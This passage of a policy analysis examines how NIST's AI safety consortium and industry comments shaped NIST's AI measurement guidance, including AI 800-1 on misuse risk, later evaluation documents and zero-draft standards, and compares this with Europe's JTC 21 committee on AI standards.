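### NIST's documents on the same subjects

In July 2024, NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues. The profile adapts NIST's general 2023 framework to generative AI. It lists 12 risks, from invented facts to help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests actions for managing them.

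In the profile, NIST mentions the consortium, which it set up to continue the work that Biden's order began. The acknowledgements thank a different body, the Generative AI Public Working Group, which NIST opened to volunteers in 2023. Some people probably belonged to both. But NIST was already asking for public comments on its drafts on 7 May 2024, three months after it announced the consortium's first members, so the members had little time to influence the early text (NIST, 2024).

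The same request covered NIST's work on synthetic content, and the final report, AI 100-4, followed in November 2024. It surveys ways of showing where a picture or recording came from, such as watermarks (signals hidden in the content) and signed metadata (a record attached to the file that reveals tampering). One of the consortium's five working groups covered the same subject, but it is unclear whether its members contributed to the report.

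AI 800-1 is the closest match to the consortium's work on severe misuse. The AI Safety Institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January. Its seven objectives for developers are to identify how someone might misuse a model, plan for that misuse, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk of releasing it, reduce that risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do this.

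NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, but did not mention the consortium. Some consortium members had commented through the same public channel as everyone else. One was the Centre for the Governance of AI. Schuett, who co-wrote its comments, belonged to a task force in the consortium's fifth working group. CDT and Data & Society (2024), two non-profits that described themselves as active members, wanted assessments of misuse to take account of social and economic conditions. They may have said the same things inside the consortium, but outsiders can see only the public comments.

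The second draft gained a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse, less than six weeks after members had presented their takeaways on that subject. The institute may well have used those takeaways, but it could also have written the appendix from its own research and the public comments, and it is unclear from the announcement which it did. NIST also had other sources, including *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for information it published in October 2024 about specialised models, such as those trained on chemical or biological data.

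Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST seems not to have published a final version. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, lists only the draft. The most likely reason for the lack of a final version is that Trump revoked Biden's order, on which the draft partly relied, five days after the draft was released. NIST could still have finished the guidance, since the draft also cited a 2020 law that remained in force, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to do so.

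### The evaluation guidance of 2026

NIST's next documents were about how to test AI well for any purpose. In January 2026 CAISI released a draft of AI 800-2, which covers how to choose benchmarks that software can run and mark, how to run them and how to report the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the advice reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. Some of those organisations are presumably consortium members, but they would have influenced this draft through their dealings with CAISI rather than through the consortium.

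NIST's AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, followed in February. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark, which it calls benchmark accuracy, from its accuracy on the larger subject those questions are drawn from, which it calls generalized accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 per cent, but if the questions are a random sample from the subject, its generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent. The paper analyses the results of 22 models on three benchmarks and finds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

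The researchers also used a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. On one science benchmark, the question-writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. An evaluator could use such a mismatch to look for badly written questions.

This general measurement science is also useful for measuring dangerous capabilities. The best model scored about 67 per cent on DualChem, Scale AI's 600-question chemistry test. By the same arithmetic, that score has a margin of error of about four points if the questions are a fair sample of the subject, so a model that scored 65 per cent might be just as capable.

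AI 800-4, published in March, covers monitoring AI systems after release. NIST (2026) based it on a literature review and three workshops that CAISI held in 2025, where participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on field studies and incident tracking. The consortium was mostly quiet that year, so NIST could evidently gather practitioners' advice without it.

### How a zero draft reaches a standards body

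The consortium's best-documented contribution is to NIST's zero drafts of future standards. NIST began the project as a pilot in March 2025, and its process has six steps.

1. NIST proposes topics and asks outsiders which matter most. It offered four and chose two: the documentation of data sets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems (TEVV). It passed over synthetic content and a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems.
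2. NIST publishes an outline and invites comments. The TEVV outline came out in July 2025 and the documentation outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), in September.
3. NIST writes a full draft and revises it after more comments. The documentation draft reached this stage in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. On its project page, NIST still listed TEVV only as an outline in mid-August.
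4. NIST submits the finished text to a standards body. It plans to send the documentation draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
5. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the text to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. SC 42 then decides whether to accept it as a project.
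6. If SC 42 accepts, its members revise the text until they reach consensus. NIST expects to contribute heavily, but it will have no special authority and does not plan to maintain its own version.

Members of the consortium can advise NIST during the first three steps. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards, lists the consortium as one of four sources of input, along with email, listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, and a working group that coordinates standards. Given Dunietz's role, the slides are good evidence that this channel existed, but they don't show how much advice came through it.

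The consortium may have contributed little to the documentation draft. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) credits "extensive stakeholder input" without mentioning the consortium. NIST announced the consortium's documentation group only in May 2026, two months before it published the draft, and did not expect the consortium's activities to resume in earnest until August. The new group therefore probably inherited the project.

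Amironesei and Dunietz are more open about industry's interest. They write that many stakeholders, "most notably from industry", had told NIST that standard documentation would save time, effort and expertise. Such savings would give firms a reason to volunteer for a common template. But NIST does not identify these firms as consortium members, and they could have made this point by email or at a listening session.

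The TEVV draft is likely to be even more general. NIST describes it as an overarching framework for designing tests of particular systems, and does not plan to concentrate on specific methods. A bank could use it to decide what evidence it needs about a chatbot. A biosecurity laboratory could use it too, but would still have to work out how to tell whether a model gives useful advice about viruses.

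### What has appeared since August 2026

Between August and early December 2026, the consortium does not seem to have published anything of its own. On 7 August, NIST announced a relevant draft, AI 200-2, which was open for comment until 6 October. The draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), presents a four-stage method for building an assessment out of smaller tests, which NIST calls events. A hospital assessing a note-taking assistant might have doctors dictate 50 consultations in one event and, in a second, try to make the assistant reveal another patient's records. The consortium's TEVV group works on a similar subject, but NIST's announcement does not mention the consortium.

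NIST's new platform for grading models is also separate. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST planned to start that summer with a limited number of outside models and to expand in four phases. NIST warned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few data sets and tasks.

The task groups may be active despite the lack of output, because four months is a short time for so many organisations to restart and finish a document.

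### What a buyer or developer could measure

A buyer could use the documentation draft to measure how complete and comparable suppliers' descriptions are. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that summarise patients' notes. It can compare the suppliers' entries under the eight headings of the basic template for models, which include intended use, training, evaluation and governance. If one supplier reports errors in 4 per cent of summaries and the other leaves out the evaluation heading, the hospital can ask about the missing evaluation, but it can't yet tell which model is better.

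A supplier that left out evaluation could still claim to conform, because the basic template requires only enough information to identify the model. NIST's more detailed default version recommends reporting test results but does not require it. In that version, Amironesei and Dunietz recommend analyzing a model's risks only if someone has already publicly traced harm to that model or a similar one. This condition would cover a familiar problem, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it might not cover the first model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, because nobody would yet have made one with a model's help.

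Anyone may write a stricter version, called a "profile", that makes an optional heading compulsory for a particular use. A government department could use one to demand the results of dangerous-capability tests from every developer it buys from, although somebody would still have to create the tests.

The draft also covers only data sets and models, not complete AI systems. A filter that stops a chatbot from answering dangerous questions is part of the system, so a supplier could follow the template without describing the filter. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the center objected that many of the most significant risks arise from how components interact. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature. NIST has asked the consortium's documentation group for templates for systems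 and tests as well, so members may have a chance to fill this gap.

A developer that followed AI 800-1 would instead measure what NIST calls marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. To estimate part of it, a developer might ask 40 people with no training in biology to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Say 20 use only the internet and four succeed, while the other 20 also have the model and seven succeed. The success rate is 35 per cent with the model and 20 per cent without it, but a difference of three people could easily be chance, so the developer would need a larger trial.

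Even a reliable result would cover only part of an attack. If an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of managing each one, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. A model that raises the chance to 80 per cent at one step raises the overall chance to only 5 per cent, but a model that does so at every step raises it to about 33 per cent. A developer that tested a single step could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the danger. NIST warns that a model may help with only some of the steps, and that others may depend on physical equipment.

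NIST also notes that tests requiring few resources may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm, and that the most realistic tests may be too dangerous or unethical to run. It adds that some of the necessary knowledge is secret and that developers may not employ anyone who has it. The guidelines can help a developer plan a study, but following them would not necessarily produce a score that buyers could use to compare models.

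These difficulties could explain the documentation draft's progress without capture. NIST chooses zero-draft topics that already have a "science-backed body of work", and in AI 800-1 it called methods for managing misuse risk "still nascent". That criterion would favour documentation over dangerous capabilities even if no company had expressed a view.

### Counting the products by purpose

The inventory below includes the three presentations and the nine NIST documents. It leaves out requests for information, NIST's grading platform, CAISI's evaluations of particular models, and work under separate agreements, such as DualChem.

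| Item | Date | Latest known status | Main purpose | Known link to the consortium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-reporting template | December 2024 | apparently unpublished | conformity | members presented it |
| Chemical and biological takeaways | December 2024 | apparently unpublished | dangerous capabilities | members presented them |
| Assessments of safeguards | December 2024 | unclear | dangerous capabilities | members presented them |
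| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | July 2024 | final | conformity | a mention as background |
| Synthetic content (AI 100-4) | November 2024 | final | interoperability | unclear |
| Misuse risk (AI 800-1) | January 2025 | second draft | dangerous capabilities | some members commented publicly |
| TEVV zero draft | July 2025 | outline | conformity | one of four sources of input |
| Automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) | January 2026 | draft | general measurement science | none known |
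| Statistical models (AI 800-3) | February 2026 | final | general measurement science | none known |
| Monitoring after release (AI 800-4) | March 2026 | final | general measurement science | none known |
| Documentation zero draft (AI 300-1) | July 2026 | draft | conformity | one of four sources of input |
| TEVV-Athlon (AI 200-2) | August 2026 | draft | general measurement science | none known |

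The documentation draft counts as conformity work because it sets requirements that a supplier can claim to meet, although it would also help interoperability. The safeguard assessments are classified the same way as the safety and security group, whose members presented them.

| Main purpose | Members' presentations | NIST documents up to January 2025 | NIST documents since then | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
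| Conformity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Interoperability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| General measurement science | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Five of the twelve items are classified here as conformity or interoperability. The count could be as low as three if the TEVV outline and the synthetic content report were classified as measurement science, or as high as eight if AI 800-1, the safeguards work and the TEVV-Athlon were classified as conformity, since a company might use any of those three to show that it had been careful.

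The change over time is less sensitive to such choices. Three of the six items up to January 2025 dealt with dangerous capabilities, but none of the six since then is mainly about them. Each period had two items on conformity, while items on general measurement science rose from none to four. If firms had been steering NIST towards compliance, one would expect more growth in conformity items. Firms may also value better statistics, but so do universities, and NIST's own scientists would probably have chosen the subject without encouragement.

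The government has continued to work on dangerous capabilities by testing models through CAISI and paying contractors for chemical and biological benchmarks. But it has stopped, or at least paused, releasing general guidance that any developer or university could use.

Only five of the items, the three presentations and the two zero drafts, have a documented contribution from the consortium. Three are conformity work and two concern dangerous capabilities. But only the zero drafts are clearly available to the public, and both are conformity work. They therefore give a much more one-sided impression of the consortium than attending the December 2024 meeting would have.

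### What the missing records could hide

In May 2026, FedScoop pointed out the lack of public records and added that "it's been unclear what the organization has been doing". So few products are known that a few unknown ones could change the balance of topics. If members had also completed five papers that nobody outside has seen, all about dangerous capabilities, seven of the ten items linked to the consortium would be on that subject. If all five were instead templates and checklists, eight of the ten would be about conformity.

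The public record may understate the work on dangerous capabilities, because a paper on how to test a model's knowledge of toxins might contain details that NIST would not want to publish, whereas a template is useless unless people can get it. The record may also understate conformity work, much of which leaves little trace. A firm might spend months persuading a group to change a definition or drop a heading, and the result would be a few words in a document under NIST's name. NIST also chose which work to describe in December 2024, when the President's order made dangerous capabilities a priority, and it may have passed over more routine projects.

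The inventory could also misstate members' contribution because of how NIST gives credit. It understates the contribution if members wrote parts of AI 800-1 and NIST did not mention it, and overstates it if hardly any advice on the zero drafts came through the consortium.

Researchers may eventually be able to fill some of these gaps. Written comments on the documentation draft become part of the public record, so it may be possible to compare what firms, universities and advocacy groups asked for with what NIST changed. There seems to be no similar record of what members say in task groups, and the 2026 agreement limits what they can reveal. NIST has said it may acknowledge significant contributions in the final documentation draft. If it names individual members, outsiders will have some direct evidence of who influenced the text.

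## What member firms have asked NIST to measure

Trade bodies asked NIST for consistent guidance and common ways of sharing information, but in 2024 all six frontier developers in the consortium also asked Congress to fund government testing of AI systems before release. Firms' public letters therefore only partly support the assumption that firms want formats and compliance tools more than tests of dangerous capabilities. The theory that members draw the consortium towards those formats and tools depends on this assumption. Firms and advocacy groups disagreed most clearly about who should run the tests and who should see the results.

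### The sample

This section draws mainly on 12 comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, NIST's unfinished guidance on the misuse of powerful models. NIST accepted comments on that draft from 26 July to 9 September 2024. Six of the 12 come from bodies that speak wholly or partly for companies, and six from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The section also uses two comments on the second draft and three letters to Congress.

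These 12 comments are a convenience sample, drawn from those that organisations published themselves or the trade press reported. More than 70 experts sent feedback on the first draft. Organisations that publish their comments probably want legislators and customers to see them. No individual company submitted any of the 12, so banks and assurance firms are missing. The sample also includes no responses to the White House's 2025 consultation on its AI Action Plan, so it cannot show whether firms asked for different things once Trump was in office.

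### The letters to Congress

In April 2024 more than 80 organisations, led by groups including the software trade body BSA and the Center for AI Safety, asked Congress to give NIST all the money it had requested for AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). In July about 50 organisations asked a Senate committee to write the AI Safety Institute into law. They were open about wanting influence over NIST's work. One reason they gave, the Federation reported, was that companies of all sizes and other interested parties would "continue to have a voice" in standards and guidelines.

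The third letter is the most directly relevant to measurement. In October 2024, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade body, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 64 other signatories asked the leaders of both houses of Congress for an institute "focused on research and development and pre-deployment testing and evaluation" (ITI and ARI, 2024). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed. About two-thirds of the signatories were companies or trade bodies, and the rest included FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm. Congress passed neither of the bills that the signatories supported.

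The large developers probably would not have signed the letter if they had wanted the government to stay out of testing, but they offered little by signing. The letter mentioned the "resilience and safety" of AI systems but not biological weapons, and it did not propose requiring developers to submit to tests. Government staff would do the testing at public expense, the arrangement that benefits developers most. The developers largely got what they asked for, since CAISI kept testing models after the change of president. They had not asked for the consortium to do this work, so the decline of testing there neither fulfils their request nor goes against it.

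The letters are weaker evidence about assurance firms. BABL AI signed in July (BigDATAwire, *BABL AI Joins Over 45 Organizations in Urging Congress*, 2024), and Trustible signed in October. The October letter does not mention audits or templates, and its signatories include two venture capital firms but no banks. The idea that auditors and banks are the members keenest on conformity work is therefore still based on what they sell and buy, not on anything they wrote to NIST or Congress in this sample.

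### What trade bodies wanted from AI 800-1

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which had nearly 400 member companies, came closest to what the theory predicts. SIIA (2024) wanted safety standards to be "coherent and interoperable" to reduce the work for companies operating in several countries. It also asked NIST to label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance explained how to carry it out. Colorado had already drawn on NIST guidance in its AI statute, and SIIA worried that other governments might turn a voluntary suggestion into a duty that nobody knew how to fulfil. Although NIST cannot override state laws, it can word its guidance so that it is harder to copy into them.

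Yet SIIA also asked NIST to "prioritize the development of measurement science for misuse risk", with guidance that people could apply consistently across systems. That work would address both dangerous capabilities and interoperability. Similarly, the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open models, thought NIST should recommend research into safety protocols instead of expecting developers to use protocols that did not exist. A firm could ask for more research because it wants better tests or because it wants to delay an obligation, and readers could not tell which from its letter.

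BSA (2024), which described itself as a consortium participant, wrote the most detailed comment of the group. It complained that companies red-team their models in different ways, which makes it hard for a company to use the results to compare the safety of its products with that of other systems. It wanted standard methods to make such comparisons easier, a commercial request that a biosecurity researcher might well make too.

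BSA was much less keen on testing by outside experts. In its first draft, NIST suggested that developers consider letting external experts experiment freely with a model to find ways to misuse it. BSA replied that this could expose trade secrets and create new security vulnerabilities, and that internal testing could achieve the same goal. It accepted that outside experts might be useful for assessing biological weapons risks but thought in-house teams might be enough for many other risks. BSA also objected to public reports that included test results and data sources.

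Microsoft and OpenAI were members of BSA at the time, and a month later both signed the letter asking for government testing. The two positions are compatible if the government keeps its findings confidential. A developer can then learn from a test, and perhaps reassure officials, without revealing its model's faults to competitors or journalists.

BSA also asked NIST to use the template that BSA had just published for passing information along the supply chain. The template has 14 items for a developer to supply, including the model's name, intended use, known limitations and an overview of its training data. One item covers the data used for testing, but none is specifically for test results, including those from dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer could mention a dangerous ability under "known limitations", though that would be an odd place for it. A trade body in the consortium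 was thus asking NIST to adopt a common format that would have revealed little about severe risks.

The remaining industry comments were more general. ITI wanted NIST to specify what organisations should disclose and to whom, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks*. TechNet, a network of technology executives, praised NIST's role in developing AI testing standards. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), which represents the large developers, commended the institute for the draft.

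### What advocacy groups and researchers wanted

The Center for Democracy & Technology and the research institute Data & Society, both consortium members, wanted NIST to measure more kinds of harm. NIST's first draft explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination. The two groups argued that these are inseparable from misuse. For example, fake intimate images mostly target women, and a filter meant to catch them may work badly on pictures of gay and transgender people.

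They also doubted that a developer's test of a model shows how a product built on it will behave. For example, a developer might measure a model's capacity for deception by how well it bluffs at poker, which may have little to do with how it behaves in a customer's product. So they asked NIST to tell developers how to interpret such indirect measures and how to explain the uncertainty to the companies that use their models. Such guidance is part of metrology, and it would benefit businesses that buy AI as much as the public.

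In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, said later guidance was needed on accidents and on models that pursue the wrong goals. Stanford HAI (2024) supported the draft overall. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024), a free-market research centre, complained that NIST had treated open-source AI as an "inconvenient afterthought".

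By the second draft, CDT's main request was close to the opposite of BSA's. CDT (2025) wanted developers to consult independent experts when designing capability tests, include them on red teams, and give independent evaluators access to models before release. It reasoned that a developer's employees have a strong interest in how a risk assessment turns out. CDT accepted that outsiders would need rules to protect proprietary information. It also asked developers to use monitoring methods that do not expose individual users' conversations.

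The table compares requests on the first draft with what NIST did in the second.

| Request | Bodies speaking for companies | Others | Second draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cover the rest of the supply chain | AI Alliance, BSA, ITI, SIIA, TechNet | CDT and Data & Society | new section |
| Make allowance for open models | AI Alliance, SIIA | Mercatus Center | revised text |
| Say more about measuring misuse or reading test results | BSA, SIIA | CDT and Data & Society | new appendix |
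| Admit that some practices are not yet feasible | AI Alliance, SIIA | none | new footnote |
| Align with other frameworks or countries | AI Alliance, SIIA | none | no clear change |
| Ask for less public disclosure | BSA, SIIA | none | unclear |
| Include bias and discrimination | none | CDT and Data & Society | not included |
| Address accidents or misalignment | none | MIRI | not included |

NIST's clearest changes answered requests from both companies and other groups. It added a footnote on a point that only industry bodies had raised, and it turned down both requests that only the other groups had made. This tilts slightly towards industry, but the sample is small, and the scope of NIST's assignment could also explain the refusals. Biden's order had asked for guidance on models that threaten security or public safety, so NIST would have had to widen that assignment to cover bias. CDT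 itself agreed in 2025 that one document could not practically cover every risk.

### From request to second draft

The new supply chain section is the easiest change to trace. In the first draft, NIST wrote that others besides the original developer had important roles in managing misuse, "but they are not the focus of this document". The AI Alliance quoted this passage and asked NIST either to cover everyone involved with a model or to ask less of the original developer. SIIA wanted the wider coverage partly to "avoid unrealistic expectations of developers". BSA argued that a developer often cannot see how a customer's customer uses its model, so the companies that deploy AI may be better placed to watch for misuse.

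In the second draft, NIST added two pages of suggestions for eight kinds of participant, from cloud providers to ordinary users. For instance, websites hosting models for download could ban harmful uses in their terms of service and look for evidence of misuse. It also said auditors could help define standards and make audits more reliable. Even if no assurance firm had asked for this, it would create work for them.

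Groups outside industry also wanted this change. CDT welcomed it and noted that it had made the same point about the first draft. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had asked for safety recommendations specific to third parties. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter rules on advanced AI, also praised the expanded guidance in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

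These groups wanted the same section for different reasons. Trade bodies hoped to move some responsibility away from developers, while CDT wanted other companies to take on responsibilities alongside developers. NIST's text is closer to CDT's position. Developers remain the main audience, and all seven objectives still apply to them, including monitoring for misuse. NIST conceded only that in many cases developers "may share responsibility with downstream actors."

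Several groups saw their own influence in the draft. The AI Alliance states on its website that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations" (AI Alliance), and CDT and the Center for AI Policy each noticed changes in line with their advice. All three could be right, but organisations have reason to tell their supporters that an agency listened, and NIST did not publish which comments led to which changes. There is also no final text to show whether the section was kept.

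In a second change, more closely related to measurement, NIST stated in the new draft's scope that the document covers the marginal risk a model adds. SIIA, the AI Alliance and TechFreedom, a think tank, had all asked for this. The idea was already in the first draft, where NIST told developers to compare their models with other models and digital tools.

The choice of comparison can greatly affect the result. Suppose 20 per cent of novices can complete a risky procedure using only the internet, 34 per cent with an existing free model, and 36 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 16 percentage points compared with the internet but only two compared with the free model. If ten developers in turn each released a model two points better than the last, none would seem to add much danger, yet novices' success rate would have risen by 20 points. Comparing a new model with the best existing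 one is scientifically reasonable, because a developer should not be blamed for help that was already available, but firms also have a clear interest in that comparison.

### Accounts of taking part

Public first-hand accounts of the consortium's work seem very rare. BSA wrote only that it was "pleased to participate", and CDT wrote only that it was an active member. Neither described a meeting, a disagreement or a failed project.

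In its comment, SIIA, a trade body, urged NIST to "engage closely with Consortium Task Force 5.1" before finishing AI 800-1. This was a direct request to give the consortium more say over guidance on dangerous capabilities. It implies that SIIA thought the task force had not done enough on the first draft, and that it expected the group to be receptive to industry's concerns or at least to understand them. Since July 2026, the limits on public statements have made fuller accounts less likely.

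### Calls for compulsory testing in 2026

In March 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) thanked CAISI for developing voluntary guidelines on the security of AI agents. By early December, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Forum member Anthropic, had proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, with evaluators working inside the companies, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove that their safety measures work before building more capable systems.

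These proposals go well beyond what trade bodies sought in 2024, when SIIA feared that even voluntary guidance might become law. The difference is consistent with the separate interests of the few frontier developers and the hundreds of software companies that trade bodies represent. A company that only builds products on other firms' models would gain little from independent audits of those models unless its customers cared about them, and the audits might delay the next version.

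David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge is plausible in theory, because a large developer can pay for auditors and withstand a delay more easily than a small one. The charge would be more convincing if the plan applied to small developers or required tests that only the largest companies could run. Anthropic's support does not prove it, since a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also support outside testing.

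Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks preferred product liability to government approval of models. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said developers were responsible for safety and that public fear was becoming a "panic". Liability might increase demand for conformity work, because a company facing a lawsuit would want to show that it had followed a recognised standard, and a NIST document would be useful evidence.

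Some writers on the left also distrust the developers. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The administration has considered a middle course. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story from July, reported that officials were discussing an independent regulator that would check models' safety with input from industry. They were basing the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body, and that its value would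 depend on its design. Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October, but it is unclear whether it will adopt the idea.

An industry-run regulator would be easier to capture in Stigler's sense than the consortium, because it could punish firms or keep them out of the market. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. A new regulator would need tests and might take them from NIST. If developers had to pass a test to sell a model, they would have a much stronger reason to send their best people to the task group that wrote it.

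### Public letters and private requests

A firm's public letters may not reveal what it asks for in private. A trade body's comment is usually a compromise, and a member that disagrees with part of it can stay silent. Signing a letter to Congress also commits a company to little, since it can endorse government testing in principle and expect the details to come later in meetings closed to outsiders.

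A firm's requests about how a test is run could matter more than its public support for testing. For example, a developer might publicly support testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons, but privately ask the government to test only the version with safeguards, keep the results secret, or exempt small updates to existing models. Each request could have a sound technical reason, but together they could leave little for the test to detect. Conversely, a company might publicly oppose a rule to please its trade association while its researchers privately help officials write a better test.

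US lobbying reports would not settle what member firms have asked NIST to measure. They list the subjects lobbyists worked on and the agencies they contacted, but do not have to state the client's position. They also cover contacts with senior officials, but not an engineer's conversation with a NIST scientist in a task group.

NIST could provide better evidence without publishing anything dangerous. For each task group, it could list the projects members proposed, what kind of organisation proposed each one, and why NIST accepted or rejected it. It could also record the meetings it holds with outsiders before releasing a draft. Wagner used roughly this information to count the contacts behind air pollution rules. For drafts such as AI 800-1, a list matching comments to changes would help most, because readers could see whether the supply-chain section came from the AI Alliance, from CDT,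 or from a suggestion made in Task Force 5.1.

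## Industry influence in comparable standards bodies

In the European committee that writes technical standards for AI, large firms supply much of the labour and have pushed for an international standard that suited them. They failed, partly because the European Commission could check the text against a law. NIST once ran a similar group for the electricity grid, in which each type of member had a fixed seat. Researchers have interviewed experts about how AI companies influence American policy. These cases are better documented publicly than the consortium, although outsiders still have to guess who sits on the European committee.

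### How Europe writes its AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as some systems used in schools, workplaces and courts, but leaves many details open. For instance, a provider must reduce a system's risks to an acceptable level, but the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply such details, which they do through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

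Companies don't have to follow the resulting standards, but if they follow one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that they meet the corresponding requirements. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance. One sentence in a European standard could therefore determine what thousands of companies test, which gives firms a much stronger reason to help write these standards than to help write NIST's voluntary guidance.

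A draft normally passes through four stages.

1. Experts in a working group write the text and try to reach consensus.
2. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to comments in a Public Enquiry. People who do not belong to their country's standards organisation can comment too, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains.
3. National standards organisations hold a Formal Vote. Each takes its position from a national committee, which companies can usually join for a fee.
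4. The Commission checks the finished standard and decides whether to cite it.

Companies have no votes of their own in the third stage, but a company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous expert who described a meeting where people from seven countries supported similar views and turned out to have the same manager. A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described something similar. Two accounts are not enough to tell how common this is.

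### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who claimed to be involved. Of the 143 it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 16 per cent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 per cent from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the 143.

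The count is incomplete, because the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the corporate and consultancy share could range from 39 per cent, if everyone missing came from outside industry, to 68 per cent, if everyone missing came from industry. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reported about 300 experts at a meeting in May 2025, and a committee of that size would widen the range. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some types of participant were easier to find than others, but consultants seem easier to find than civil servants, because they often advertise such work on LinkedIn and civil servants have less reason to.

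The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The results are on a platform that outsiders cannot use, and the Commission gave no response rate. It is also unclear whether "independents" includes consultants paid by companies. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still provided the majority of experts.

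Industry's share of the committee is therefore probably around half, not far from its 58 to 59 per cent of the consortium. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts people and the other organisations. Some national committees do publish lists of their members. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry held more than half of the places on the French, British and Dutch committees, while civil society held 4 per cent of the places on the French committee and two of 89 on the British one.

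An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. The consortium's task groups may also leave the writing to a few members.

### The dispute over quality management

Unlike the consortium, JTC 21 also has a documented case in which outsiders can see what happened when large companies wanted a particular result. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping their products up to standard. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. According to an expert who worked on both the international and the European committees, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the European editor for this subject.

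Using ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act would have saved money for companies that already followed it. Some experts objected that the standard dealt with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act deals with products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people against its own opportunities and profits, whereas the AI Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

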